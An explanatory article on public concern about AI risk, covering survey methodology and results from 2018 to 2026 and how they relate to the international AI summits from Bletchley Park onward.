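# Public concern about AI risk and the role of government summits

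## What public concern and government summits are, and how they are connected

Public concern about AI risk is the worry people express about harm from artificial intelligence, usually in answer to survey questions. The harms range from lost jobs and fraud to a possible loss of human control over very capable systems. Governments have held a series of international summits on AI at Bletchley Park in England (2023), Seoul (2024), Paris (2025) and New Delhi (2026). Switzerland plans to host the next in Geneva in 2027. The series began with the risks of frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, and later expanded to many other subjects. In the second half of 2026, several leaders also called meetings on AI risk outside the series.

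Whether these meetings respond to public concern depends partly on what the surveys measure and partly on what a summit can produce.

### Worry, likelihood, salience and policy preference

Polls on AI often run together four things that can move independently.

Concern, in the strict sense, is a survey answer expressing worry. Pew Research Center (2026), a US research organisation, asks people whether the growing use of AI makes them more excited than concerned, more concerned than excited, or equally concerned and excited. The answers show the balance between the two feelings but not how strong they are. A person who is slightly uneasy and not at all excited counts as "more concerned", while someone who is frightened and just as thrilled counts as "equally concerned and excited".

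People can forecast how likely an outcome is without feeling anything about it. In May 2026, for example, CBS News (2026) and the polling firm YouGov asked US adults whether AI would increase the number of jobs, decrease it or have no effect. Some researchers ask for a percentage instead, particularly for catastrophic risks.

Salience is how much an issue matters to people compared with other issues. Because a question about AI alone cannot measure it, pollsters ask respondents to name the most important problem facing the country or to rank a list of issues.

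A policy preference is support for a particular course of action. According to Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don't Want It in Charge* (2026), half of Americans described themselves as worried about AI in August 2026, while 59% wanted strict regulation because of its potential risks and 25% preferred minimal regulation to promote innovation. Some people who wanted strict regulation therefore did not describe themselves as worried. Each answer option also included a reason, so no option exactly fit people who wanted strict regulation for a different reason.

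People can be very worried about AI without considering it the most pressing problem or wanting to halt its development. Suppose a 45-year-old nurse tells a pollster that she is very worried about AI and sees a 2% chance that it will cause a disaster killing millions in her lifetime. She names the cost of housing as the country's most important problem and ranks AI eleventh on a list of fifteen issues. She would make companies test new models before release, but she opposes a halt to development because she expects other countries to carry on. Even a 2% chance of such a disaster can reasonably worry someone who has more pressing problems. It would be wrong for a campaigner to count her as a supporter of a halt, or for a minister to conclude from her low ranking of AI that she wants no rules. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports a similar split in a September 2026 poll, in which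 most Americans worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people but very few favoured stopping AI completely.

### Panels, weighting and the margin of error

Most surveys in this field use panels, pools of people who have agreed to answer questions repeatedly. The American Association for Public Opinion Research (AAPOR, 2022), the pollsters' professional body, distinguishes probability samples from opt-in samples. For a probability sample, the pollster randomly selects people from a list that covers all or almost all of the population, such as a list of every residential address. An opt-in sample consists of people who chose to join, for example through social media. Pew recruits by post from randomly chosen addresses, while YouGov draws its samples from an opt-in panel, as Good Authority's *A viral poll result got debunked. People are learning the wrong lesson* points out. The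 CBS News figures therefore come from an opt-in panel.

The difference matters because some people who join panels for money do not answer honestly. In *Pew Research warns AI generated polling and fake respondents threaten survey accuracy* (2026), a Pew researcher explains that postal recruitment makes large-scale fraud harder because respondents cannot open several accounts to retake the same survey. In one opt-in survey by Pew Research Center, 12% of adults under 30 claimed to have a licence to operate a nuclear submarine, though the true share rounds to zero. The figure was 24% among respondents who gave their ethnicity as Hispanic and 2% among the rest. Insincere respondents tend to choose "yes", so they inflate rare or extreme answers most. They could also inflate agreement that AI will wipe out humanity, and age breakdowns in opt-in polls on AI deserve particular caution.

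After the interviews, the pollster weights the sample. If adults under 30 make up a fifth of the population but only a tenth of the sample, each of them counts double. CBS News and YouGov weight by gender, age, race, education and vote in the 2024 presidential election. Weighting corrects imbalances only in traits the pollster has measured, so it would not correct for a greater familiarity with AI among people who join online panels if the pollster had not measured it.

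The margin of error is the range around a percentage that sampling chance alone would produce, usually at 95% confidence. For a simple random sample the formula is:

margin = 1.96 × √(p(1−p)/n)

Here p is the proportion of respondents who gave a certain answer, from 0 to 1, and n is the number of respondents. The square root is the standard error, the typical distance between a sample's result and the true value. The factor is 1.96 because 95% of a normal distribution lies within 1.96 standard deviations of its centre. The margin is widest when p is 0.5, and pollsters usually publish this maximum margin, calculated for the whole sample.

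CBS News and YouGov interviewed 2,051 US adults on 16–18 September 2026. For a result of 50%, a simple random sample of that size has a margin of error of 1.96 × √(0.25/2,051) = 0.0216, or ±2.2 percentage points. CBS News published ±2.5 because the responses were weighted, and a result that relies heavily on a few respondents is less stable than one that counts everybody equally. Because the margin shrinks with the square root of the sample size, the effective sample is 2,051 × (2.164/2.5)², or about 1,540 people, roughly a quarter fewer than were interviewed.

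In May 2026 the same pollsters published their method for calculating the margin of error. CBS News gave the formula as 100 × √((1 + CV²)/n), where CV is the standard deviation of the weights divided by their mean. The weights ranged from 0.1 to 5.0, so the most heavily weighted respondent counted fifty times as much as the least. That poll had 2,064 respondents, slightly more than September's, but its margin was ±2.7 points because weighting reduced its effective sample size by more than a third.

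Probability panels lose precision this way too. The Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) surveyed 1,320 US adults on AI in June and July 2026 and reported a design effect of 1.67, the factor by which weighting and sample design increase the variance. The margin of error was ±3.48 points, the same as for a simple random sample of about 790 people. AAPOR (2026) tells pollsters in its disclosure rules to discuss whether their sampling error accounts for the design effect. If a pollster doesn't say, readers can check using the formula.

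Pollsters disagree about whether an opt-in poll should carry a margin of error, since the formula assumes random selection. At a conference in May 2026, the pollster Gary Langer cited earlier AAPOR language that calls such a margin misleading (Langer, 2026). AAPOR relaxed its position in 2015. Its guidance (AAPOR, 2016) lets pollsters report a measure of precision for opt-in samples if they describe the model behind it and how they checked its assumptions. Some pollsters publish a "credibility interval" instead, which looks the same as a margin of error but depends on assumptions that may be difficult to validate, as AAPOR (2023) warns.

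No version of the margin covers other kinds of error, such as a slanted question or a panel that attracts unusual people. The economists Dominitz and Manski (2024) propose a "total margin of error" that would include them and would be wider than the published figure. In every poll on AI, a subgroup also has a larger margin than the whole sample. A subgroup of 400 respondents, for example, has a margin of ±4.9 points even before weighting. When two polls each have a margin of ±2.5 points, a change of less than about 3.5 points between them could be due to chance.

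### What a summit consists of

The host government of each summit sets the theme and decides whom to invite. The series has no founding treaty or permanent secretariat. Its focus has largely followed the host's national priorities, according to *The Future of the AI Summit Series* (Velasco, Martinet and colleagues, 2025), a policy memo that drew on a workshop with organisers of earlier summits. GovAI's *The AI Summit Series* similarly notes that the scope of the first three summits widened from the safety of advanced AI to a broader set of topics, which increased the overlap with other forums.

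Which countries are invited to a summit affects what they can agree on. The UK government invited 27 countries and the European Union to Bletchley Park, while France expected more than 90 countries in Paris. A small group reaches agreement more easily, but people complain that a few rich countries are deciding for everyone else. Inviting more countries gives a summit more legitimacy but tends to produce weaker agreements.

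Much of the work of a summit takes place before the leaders arrive, when sherpas, the personal representatives of heads of state or government, prepare it. Velasco and colleagues argue that a prominent host helps sherpas because they can use the event's visibility to obtain commitments. A summit can also have two levels of attendance, as at Bletchley Park, where ministers from all the invited countries met on the first day and a smaller group of leaders agreed an additional statement on the second.

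Summits usually produce a declaration, a non-binding text that governments sign. In the declaration of 9 November 2026, reproduced in Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), developers "commit" to disclose the known risks of their models but only "acknowledge" the risk that others will remove the safeguards. Companies may also make voluntary commitments, which are public promises with no legal penalty for breaking them. The best known are the Frontier AI Safety Commitments of May 2024, in which companies at Seoul made promises about risk thresholds and about safety frameworks, which are their published rules for handling dangerous capabilities.

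The summits also have side events for researchers, campaigners and businesses. In *What got lost in the global AI summit circuit?*, Alanoca and Okolo (2026) report that these events have become more important to people who work on AI ethics and safety. They put attendance at about 100 in Bletchley Park, more than 1,000 in Paris and a recorded 600,000 in New Delhi, the first summit that was not invitation-only. That openness did not give civil-society organisations influence over the agenda, and they had no place in the main discussions on the day the heads of large technology companies attended.

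### How concern could become policy, and a rival reading

Public concern could reach policy along a chain with five links:

1. People become concerned about AI, and the issue is salient enough for politicians to notice.
2. Governments put AI risk on their agenda and call a summit, or agree to attend one.
3. Governments reach a shared understanding of what the risks are and how strong the evidence is.
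4. Governments and companies commit themselves to particular actions.
5. Parliaments pass laws, or companies change how they build and release models.

The chain can break at any point. If most voters resemble the nurse, concern is widespread but gives politicians little reason to act. A government may also call a summit for reasons unrelated to public opinion, such as prestige or the hope of investment. Some participants see shared understanding as an aim in itself. The Future of Life Institute (2024), a campaign group that attended the Bletchley Park summit, recommended there that governments establish a common understanding of how severe and urgent the risks are. Governments can agree on that and still do nothing about it. Summits may also influence public opinion. Velasco and colleagues credit them with raising awareness of AI risks, and a well-publicised summit could increase the concern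 that later polls record.

The rival view is that the summit is itself the response to public concern. A government facing a worried public calls a summit and signs a declaration to signal that it takes the matter seriously, without changing law, spending or company conduct. Such signalling requires little of the government, and it may satisfy voters who want to see action but do not follow the details.

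A single announcement rarely shows whether governments are making slow progress or merely signalling. In September 2026, US and Chinese officials discussed an emergency mechanism for notifying each other of serious AI incidents. VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026) reported that the mechanism was not yet operational by mid-November. Two months is a short time to build such a system, so the delay fits both explanations equally well.

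Other observations would help tell the two apart. If concern drives the agenda, risk should take up more of a summit when concern rises. If concern stays high while the theme changes with the host, concern is not driving the agenda. If commitments change conduct, companies that signed should act differently from similar companies that did not, and should do things they had not already planned. Laws need the same check, since a parliament may have been drafting a bill before any summit took place. For example, Velasco and colleagues say that the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI built on the summit commitments. One could test that by looking for provisions in the code that appear in the commitments but not in earlier EU drafts. If the summits are signalling, political pressure should ease after the meeting even though nothing else has changed. Velasco, Schuler and colleagues are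 sympathetic to the series, but their follow-up to the earlier memo, *The Future of the AI Summit Series* (2026), argues that informal structures and host-driven agendas limit the summits' long-term effect on policy.

### The main meetings, 2023 to 2026

The autumn meetings of 2026 had different conveners. Presidents Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in Washington in September and agreed on a channel for AI safety, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). They met again in Shenzhen on 19 November and reached an understanding on military AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that this understanding did not appear in any written statement. Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026) reports that President Emmanuel Macron of France called the remote meeting of 9 November. Associated Press' *King Charles III and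 tech leaders unveil principles* describes the two gatherings of technology companies under King Charles III.

| Date | Place | Host | Type of outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–2 November 2023 | Bletchley Park | United Kingdom | Declaration; leaders' statement |
| 21–22 May 2024 | Seoul | South Korea and United Kingdom | Declaration; company commitments |
| 10–11 February 2025 | Paris | France | Declaration |
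| February 2026 | New Delhi | India | Declaration |
| September 2026 | Dumfries House, Scotland | King Charles III | Discussion |
| 23 September 2026 | New York | UN Security Council | Discussion |
| September 2026 | Washington | United States | Bilateral agreement |
| 9 November 2026 | Online | France | Declaration by states and companies |
| 19 November 2026 | Shenzhen | China | Unwritten bilateral understanding |
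| 4 December 2026 | London | King Charles III | Voluntary principles |

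## The first surveys of attitudes to AI risk, 2018 to 2022

When researchers first surveyed attitudes to AI risk, no government had held a summit on the subject and many people used AI without knowing it. In June 2018 Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe, political scientists working with the University of Oxford's Center for the Governance of AI, asked Americans which of ten technologies used AI. All ten relied on AI or machine learning. Zhang and Dafoe (2019) report in *Artificial Intelligence* that 63% of respondents picked virtual assistants such as Siri, but only 36% picked Google Search and 28% picked film and book recommendations. Inattention may explain some of the low figures, but many respondents were still judging a technology they did not recognise in their own lives.

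### A US survey from 2018

That question was part of a long survey that YouGov ran on 6–14 June 2018. According to the Center for the Governance of AI's *Appendix A*, YouGov interviewed 2,387 people from its opt-in panel and kept 2,000 who matched the US adult population on gender, age, race and education.

At the start of the survey, each respondent rated five global risks, drawn at random from a list of 15 that included AI, for their likelihood over the next ten years and the size of their impact. A global risk was defined as an event that could significantly harm at least a tenth of the world's population. Of those who rated AI, 28% put the chance of widespread harm from it at 60% or more, compared with 63% of those who rated natural disasters. If such harm occurred, 35% expected it to be severe or catastrophic, compared with 69% of those who rated weapons of mass destruction. Only 573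 people rated AI, which gives a margin of error of about ±4 points before weighting, but both gaps are far larger than that. The Center for the Governance of AI's *Appendix B* gives the full questionnaire and results.

Zhang and Dafoe suggest that the average American may not have regarded AI as a serious global risk, or may have expected the harm to come more than ten years later. The order of the risks is more informative than the percentages, which, taken literally, imply that about eight of the 15 disasters would happen within a decade. Zhang and Dafoe warn against reading the percentages literally, and suspect that respondents tended to choose the middle of the scale, a chance of 40–60%.

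Later in the survey, respondents rated 13 problems that AI might create, with each person again seeing five. They said how likely each problem was to affect large numbers of people within ten years, and how important it was for companies and governments to manage it carefully. Data privacy, cyber attacks, surveillance and online manipulation ranked highest. The press was covering all four widely at the time, as Zhang and Dafoe (2019) note in *U.S. Public Opinion on the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*. But respondents considered all 13 problems important. The share who chose "very important" ranged only from 64% for data privacy to 53% for failures of critical AI systems.

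Respondents rated critical failures, described as accidents that could kill a tenth of humanity or more, as slightly less important than a milder item about AI systems that act against their users' values. Zhang and Dafoe think people discounted the catastrophe because it seemed improbable. The likelihood ratings fit that explanation poorly, since 41% put the chance that critical failures would affect large numbers of people worldwide at 60% or more. The figure for harm from AI in general was only 28%, although a disaster on this scale would be one form of such harm. Some respondents may have been thinking of an ordinary power cut. In any case, few people seem to have had a settled estimate to apply to both questions.

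Zhang and Dafoe also asked about high-level machine intelligence, which they defined as machines that can do almost all economically relevant tasks better than the median human. *High-level machine intelligence*, a chapter of their Center for the Governance of AI report, puts support for developing it at 31% and opposition at 27%. AI in general was more popular, with 41% in favour and 22% against. Of those asked, 27% expected high-level machine intelligence to be good for humanity in the long run and 34% expected it to be bad, including 12% who chose the worst option, "Extremely bad, possibly human extinction".

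The 12% figure is the share of people who considered a terrible outcome the most likely one, not an estimate of the chance of extinction. Someone who saw a 10% chance of extinction would probably have chosen a different answer. In a 2016 survey by Katja Grace and colleagues, AI researchers gave the same outcome an average probability of 9%, so the two figures measure different things. The answer chosen by the 12% also combined extinction with anything else "extremely bad", and some of them may not have answered sincerely.

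Respondents had little confidence in international organisations, which might organise an international response. Only 28% had a great deal or a fair amount of confidence in them to manage AI in the public's interest, compared with just over 40% for technology companies. The same share, 28%, thought there was at least a 60% chance that the US and China could cooperate on making AI safe. In MIT Technology Review's *Americans want to regulate AI but don't trust anyone to do it*, Dafoe warned that the lack of a consensus in favour of advanced AI could lead to a political backlash.

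### Help or harm in 142 countries

Lloyd's Register Foundation, a British safety charity, included a single question about AI in its World Risk Poll, which it describes as the first global study of worry and risk (Lloyd's Register Foundation, 2019). *Global Attitudes Towards AI, Machine Learning & Automated Decision Making* (Neudert, Knuutila and Howard, 2020) analyses the answers of 154,195 people in 142 countries, whom Gallup interviewed for the poll between May 2019 and January 2020. Gallup drew probability samples of at least 1,000 people in each country. The response rate was 6% in North America and 80% in Middle and Western Africa, so the North American figures depend much more on weighting.

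Interviewers described AI as "machines or robots that can think and make decisions" and asked respondents whether it would mostly help or mostly harm people in their country over the next 20 years. Worldwide, 40% said it would mostly help and 30% mostly harm. People were more wary of genetically modified food, which 48% considered more likely to harm than help.

Gallup repeated the question in 2021 with 125,911 people in 121 countries. According to Lloyd's Register Foundation's *World Risk Poll 2021* (2022), 39% expected AI to mostly help and 28% expected it to mostly harm, while 30% had no opinion or did not know. The world totals had hardly changed, but some regional figures had.

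| Region | Mostly help / mostly harm, 2019 (Neudert and colleagues) | Mostly help / mostly harm, 2021 (Lloyd's Register Foundation) |
|---|---|---|
| East Asia | 59% / 11% | 57% / 13% |
| Middle East | 38% / 33% | 32% / 32% |
| South Asia | 31% / 33% | 31% / 36% |
| North America | 41% / 47% | 33% / 34% |
| Latin America and Caribbean | 26% / 49% | 30% / 34% |

The results for Africa are even harder to interpret. Neudert and colleagues found more optimists than pessimists there in 2019, by 41% to 31%. In 2021 pessimists outnumbered optimists in all four African regions the Foundation used, including by 51% to 22% in Eastern Africa.

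Opinion may have changed during the pandemic, but the two analyses also seem to handle responses from people without a view differently. In Neudert and colleagues' analysis, 12% of North Americans answered "neither" and none answered "don't know", whereas in 2021 about a third had no opinion or did not know. That could explain the fall in both columns for North America, but it would not easily explain the reversal in Africa. East Asian optimism is the only large regional difference that is stable across both years. South Korea, which co-hosted the second AI summit three years later, had the widest gap of any country in 2021, with 70% expecting help and 15% expecting harm.

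### What each question format does to the answers

The form of the question considerably affected some of these results. Asking people whether they agree with a statement invites agreement bias, the tendency to say yes whatever the content. In a 2017 Eurobarometer, one of its regular surveys of EU residents, the European Commission asked people whether they agreed that "Robots and artificial intelligence are technologies that require careful management". They could totally agree, tend to agree, tend to disagree, totally disagree or say they did not know. Zhang and Dafoe report that 88% agreed and 7% disagreed. When they put the same statement to Americans, along with variants that mentioned only AI or only robots, agreement was within a few points of 82% for every version. It is hard to think of a reason to oppose "careful management" of anything, so we can learn little from these answers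 about the rules people wanted. Agreement bias has limits, however, since only 27% agreed and 49% disagreed when Zhang and Dafoe offered the statement that automation and AI would create more jobs than they eliminated.

The Eurobarometer also shows how readily people make up opinions on the spot. Fewer than half of EU residents had heard, read or seen anything about AI in the previous year, yet 95% took a position on how to manage it. In the American survey, 87% gave a probability that high-level machine intelligence would exist within ten years, though most had probably never considered the matter before. Their median answer was 54%, while the researchers in Grace's survey did not expect the probability to reach 50% until 2061.

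A "don't know" option lets undecided people opt out, which changes the headline figure. When asked about the long-run effect of high-level machine intelligence, 18% of Americans chose "don't know". The share expecting harm was 34% of all respondents, but 42% of those who gave an opinion. To calculate averages, Zhang and Dafoe replaced each "don't know" with the mean of the other answers, which in effect assumes that undecided people would have answered like everyone else.

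The World Risk Poll also forces people who expect plenty of both help and harm to pick a side. Only 2% answered "neither" in 2021. Kelley, Moessner and colleagues (2020) surveyed 10,005 people in eight countries and named their paper, *Exciting, Useful, Worrying, Futuristic*, after the four main themes they found. A forced choice between help and harm sets two of those themes, exciting and worrying, against each other.

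An average can hide strong views, as can the balance of excitement and concern that Pew first measured in 2021. The researchers in Grace's survey put the chance of an extremely good outcome at 27% and of an extremely bad one at 9%. When Zhang and Dafoe converted these forecasts to a scale from −2 to 2, the average was 0.08. A reader who saw only that average would think the researchers expected little to happen.

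Comparing AI with other risks avoids some of these problems, since a respondent's tendency to exaggerate every risk affects the comparison less. But the result depends on which other risks are listed. Large-scale cyber attacks were a separate item among the 15 global risks, so a respondent who feared AI mainly as a tool for hackers may have recorded that fear under cyber attacks and given AI a low score.

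Earlier questions can also influence answers to later ones, which is called an order effect. Zhang and Dafoe shuffled the items within each list but kept the lists in a fixed sequence. Respondents read about five uses of AI, such as translation and blocking spam, before saying whether they supported it. Before the question on high-level machine intelligence, they had also read about five problems with AI and an arms race between the US and China, and about half had read a warning of catastrophic accidents. That reading may partly explain the ten-point drop in support between the two questions.

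### Familiarity and daily use

None of these surveys measured how much AI mattered to people, or could show how much they would care about it once they used it every day. *Public Attitudes on AI* (2022), a report from the University of Wisconsin–Madison, attributes Americans' mixed views partly to unfamiliarity with AI. People who are unfamiliar with it could become more or less worried as they learn.

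In 2022, there was some reason to expect concern to fall. In the World Risk Poll of 2021, 44% of people with internet access thought AI would mostly help, compared with 28% of those without, and the difference held among people with similar levels of education. In the American survey, people with computer science or engineering degrees rated all 13 problems less important than other respondents did. *Support for AI Development* (2024) describes a US survey that asked about support for AI in 82 separate weeks between 2020 and 2022, using almost the same question as Zhang and Dafoe. The average answer never fell below the midpoint of the scale.

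These comparisons are weak evidence about the future. People who study computer science probably liked the technology to begin with, and the weekly survey measured support, which can stay steady while worry grows. Answers to the World Risk Poll also suggested that people might be less relaxed about AI they had to rely on. Lloyd's Register Foundation asked whether respondents would feel safe in a car without a human driver, and 65% said they would not. The share who said they would feel safe did not exceed 45% in any country, even though majorities in several countries expected AI to mostly help.

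## The rise in concern in 2023 and the Bletchley Park summit

Americans became markedly more worried about AI between December 2022 and August 2023, after OpenAI released ChatGPT and before the British government held the first AI summit. Pew Research Center measured the change by asking whether "the increased use of artificial intelligence (AI) in daily life" made people more excited or more concerned. It randomised the order of those two answers and always put "equally concerned and excited" last (Pew Research Center, 2023). The first survey had 10,260 respondents, according to NPR's *Here's how Americans view facial recognition and driverless cars* (2022), and the next two had about 11,000 each.

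| Fieldwork | More concerned | Equally concerned and excited | More excited |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–7 November 2021 | 37% | 45% | 18% |
| 12–18 December 2022 | 38% | 46% | 15% |
| 31 July–6 August 2023 | 52% | 36% | 10% |

The 2021 question referred to "artificial intelligence computer programs", but this probably made little difference, since the first two results are almost the same. OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, less than two weeks before the second survey, when most people had not yet tried it. The third survey ended twelve weeks before the summit opened. Concern rose by 14 points. With samples this large, a change of about two points would be hard to attribute to chance, even if weighting had doubled the variance.

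Most of the 14 points came from people with mixed feelings: the "equally" group shrank by ten points and the excited group by five. Someone who moved from "equally" to "more concerned" may have become more frightened or just less enthusiastic, and the question doesn't distinguish between the two. *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (McClain and Park, 2026) shows that the change was broad, with increases of 13 to 16 points in every age group between 2022 and 2023.

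Greater awareness of AI does not explain the rise by itself. Pew Research Center's *Growing public concern about the role of artificial intelligence in daily life* reports that 33% of adults had heard a lot about AI, up seven points. But in both surveys, those people were less concerned than people who had heard a little, so an increase in their share should have slightly lowered overall concern. Concern rose within each group, from 31% to 47% among those who had heard a lot and from 39% to 58% among those who had heard a little, so what people were hearing about AI, or how they reacted to it, had changed.

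The 14-point rise is not evidence that fear of a catastrophe increased by as much, because the question did not cover what people were concerned about. In 2021, people mentioned lost jobs, surveillance, hacking and a lack of human connection, NPR reported. In August 2023, 53% said AI did more to hurt than help people keep their information private. Catastrophe was, however, the subject of the two best-known public warnings that year.

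### The pause letter and the extinction statement

In an open letter in March 2023, the Future of Life Institute asked AI developers to pause for six months the training of any system more powerful than GPT-4, which OpenAI had released that month. The letter also called for new regulators dedicated to AI, certification of AI systems, and rules on who is liable for the harm they cause. *From Turing to Tomorrow*, a history of British AI policy (Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman, 2025), lists the computer scientist Stuart Russell, Elon Musk and the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak among the signatories.

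The Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published a one-sentence statement on 30 May. It began "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" and named pandemics and nuclear war as risks of comparable scale. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports that hundreds of researchers and industry leaders signed it. They included the chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, as well as Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the scientists who developed modern AI.

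The pause letter called for companies to stop some of their training for six months. The statement called for no specific action, so the head of a company could sign it and keep training models. That made it easier for executives, and later survey respondents, to agree with.

The statement seems to have had little immediate effect on how worried people were. Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, polled 2,407 US adults on 2–3 June, days after its publication, and repeated a question from April about worry over the negative effects of AI in daily life. The answers had barely changed. A randomly chosen person in June had a 52% chance of being more worried than a randomly chosen person in April, where 50% would mean no difference. In June, 68% still worried "only a little bit" or not at all. This is compatible with Pew's result, because people can be more concerned than excited without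 being very concerned. Most of the change Pew found may also have taken place before mid-April.

### What agreement with a ready-made sentence shows

Pollsters soon asked the public about the statement. The best-known result comes from the AI Policy Institute's *Poll Shows Overwhelming Concern About Risks From AI as New Institute Launches*, which reports that 70% of the US voters polled agreed with the statement. YouGov interviewed 1,001 voters online on 18–21 July 2023, with a published margin of error of ±3.3 points. The institute, which describes its purpose as advocating for policies against catastrophic AI risk, commissioned the poll for its own launch and wanted both to gauge public opinion and to shape it.

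A sponsor with an agenda can still run a fair poll, and other organisations asked about the same statement. Rethink Priorities found 59% agreement and 26% disagreement among US adults six weeks before the AI Policy Institute's July poll. The Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation's *International survey of public opinion on AI safety*, commissioned by the British government, polled about 1,100 people in each of nine countries, including the United States, on 9–13 October. Agreement was highest in South Korea, at 56%, and lowest in Germany, at 40%, so it was at most 56% in the United States, at least 14 points below the AI Policy Institute's figure. A British poll by Public First, a research company, found 48% in agreement and 12% opposed.

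Opinion is unlikely to have swung that much in a few months. The AI Policy Institute surveyed voters, while the others surveyed adults. The panels also differed, and the options for people without a view may have differed too. In the nine-country survey, no more than 13% disagreed in any country, so a large part of each sample neither agreed nor disagreed. More people agreed than disagreed in all these polls, but the share who agreed depends heavily on who is asked and how.

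Even a reliable 70% would show only that most people find the statement acceptable when they read it. They do not have to give anything up to make AI a priority, or choose between AI and another problem. Agreement bias, which inflated support for "careful management" in the Eurobarometer, applies here too. The statement also compares AI to pandemics and nuclear war, a comparison respondents might never have made themselves. Rethink Priorities points out that agreement may not extend to the specific policies that would make AI a comparable priority.

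Agreement also does not show how likely people think extinction is. In the same June poll, respondents' estimates of the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 averaged 26%, but the median was 15% and the most common answer was about 1%. Such estimates depend on how the question is asked. When Rethink Priorities offered verbal options in an earlier survey, 66% chose "not at all likely", yet only about 13% gave a probability of exactly zero when asked for a number.

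Other large figures in the AI Policy Institute's poll also depend on the wording. It found that 76% believed AI "could eventually" threaten humanity's existence, but respondents only had to think this possible to agree. It also found 62% primarily concerned about AI and 21% primarily excited, with only 17% giving any other response. Two weeks later, Pew found 52% more concerned and 10% more excited, with 36% choosing the mixed answer. In the institute's poll, 72% of voters preferred to slow down AI development and 8% preferred to speed it up. In a Public First poll included in a review of US surveys by AI Impacts, a research group, only 33% wanted to slow down, because 39% preferred to continue at about the same pace.

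The institute acknowledged that AI was less salient than other political issues. It argued that politicians had an incentive to support a slowdown because so many voters favoured one. But low salience weakens that incentive, even when the majority is large.

### Why Sunak called a summit

In March 2023 the British government was still playing down the need for new rules. Its white paper on AI regulation said it would be "premature" to take specific regulatory action on models like those behind ChatGPT, according to Ritchie and colleagues. It also announced £100 million for a taskforce meant mainly to build the country's own AI capabilities and encourage their use. By the end of June, Prime Minister Rishi Sunak had announced a summit on AI safety, refocused the taskforce on safety, and appointed Ian Hogarth, a technology entrepreneur who had signed the pause letter, to lead it.

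Between the two, Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic attended a meeting in Downing Street. Inquirer's *UK to work with AI firms to ensure society benefits* dates it to 24 May. According to The Independent, the joint statement afterwards said they had discussed risks "ranging from disinformation and national security, to existential threats". Ritchie and colleagues write that the three executives discussed how severe the existential risk was and argued that Britain could lead an international summit. Hassabis also briefed Sunak that year on whether AI posed an existential threat, according to the New Statesman (2026).

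TIME's *Inside the U.K.'s Bold Experiment in AI Safety* (2025) gives Sunak a more active part. It reports, based on two people with knowledge of the meeting, that Sunak surprised his visitors by turning from economic opportunities to risks and asked why they had signed the extinction statement. The Center for AI Safety did not publish that statement until six days after the meeting. Sunak may have known about it in advance, or TIME's sources may have merged two conversations. TIME also reports that he invited the executives to a summit that Britain was already planning, so it is unclear whether the idea came from them. A House of Lords committee had already proposed a global summit on the ethical use of AI in 2018.

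Sunak cited expert warnings as his reason for holding the summit. In June, he told a technology conference in London that "the very pioneers of AI are warning us" about dangers, including the most extreme. ITPro Today's *World Leaders Are Gathering at the U.K.'s AI Summit* (2023) describes policymakers as panicked when he announced the summit, after the extinction statement. He also wanted Britain to be the "geographical home" of global AI safety regulation.

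There is weaker evidence that public opinion influenced the decision to hold the summit. The joint statement in May said that AI needed guardrails so that the public could be confident it was safe, and at the end of the summit Sunak (2023) spoke of giving people "the peace of mind that we will keep them safe" in *Prime Minister's speech at the AI Safety Summit*. These statements are weak evidence because politicians say such things about most policies. The timing is more informative. The Pew survey that found 52% more concerned, the AI Policy Institute's poll and the government's own nine-country survey all came after the summit was announced in June. Sunak could have learned of public concern from the press, but there is direct evidence that laboratory heads and scientists influenced him and very little that voters did.

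The British government used public opinion to support a decision it had already made. It published its survey on 27 October, five days before the summit, under the heading of "widespread support" for safety testing. In Britain, 76% agreed that independent experts should test powerful AI, and 62% supported a government-backed AI safety institute to carry out the tests. Sunak had announced such an institute the day before the survey was published. In most of the nine countries surveyed, more than half of respondents were worried about cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of human control, the risks the summit would discuss.

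### What the summit produced

Milligan and Deutsch (2023) reported in *U.K. Prime Minister Rishi Sunak pushes countries to label AI as capable* that, two weeks before the summit, Sunak was still pressing other governments to describe AI as capable of "catastrophic harm". He largely succeeded, and in the Bletchley Declaration of 1 November the signatories recognised a "potential for serious, even catastrophic, harm", whether deliberate or unintentional, from the most significant capabilities of frontier models. They singled out cybersecurity and biotechnology, and mentioned disinformation as a risk that such models may amplify.

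Britain, the 27 countries it had invited and the European Union all endorsed the text. The word "potential" helped, because it did not commit governments to a view on how likely a catastrophe is or when it might happen. Ministers who considered the risk remote could sign alongside others who thought it urgent, as could the survey respondents who agreed with the extinction statement. The declaration does not mention extinction, but it is evidence of a basic shared understanding, since governments that had said little about catastrophic risk from AI now accepted in writing that it deserved their attention.

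China's signature mattered most. Some Conservative politicians opposed inviting China, but Sunak's team thought an agreement without it would mean far less, and nobody was sure China would accept. Ritchie and colleagues call the resulting agreement the first joint commitment on global AI risk by all the leading AI nations. However, Prothom Alo, a Bangladeshi newspaper, carried a report that China was not invited to the more sensitive discussions on the second day.

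On that second day, a smaller group agreed on an arrangement for testing new models before and after release. It consisted of governments from the G7 and the EU, together with Australia, South Korea and Singapore, and companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft. Fewer countries agreed to test models together than had agreed there was a risk. Perrigo (2023) noted in *U.K.'s AI Safety Summit Ends With Limited, but Meaningful, Progress* that details of the access to the models were "light".

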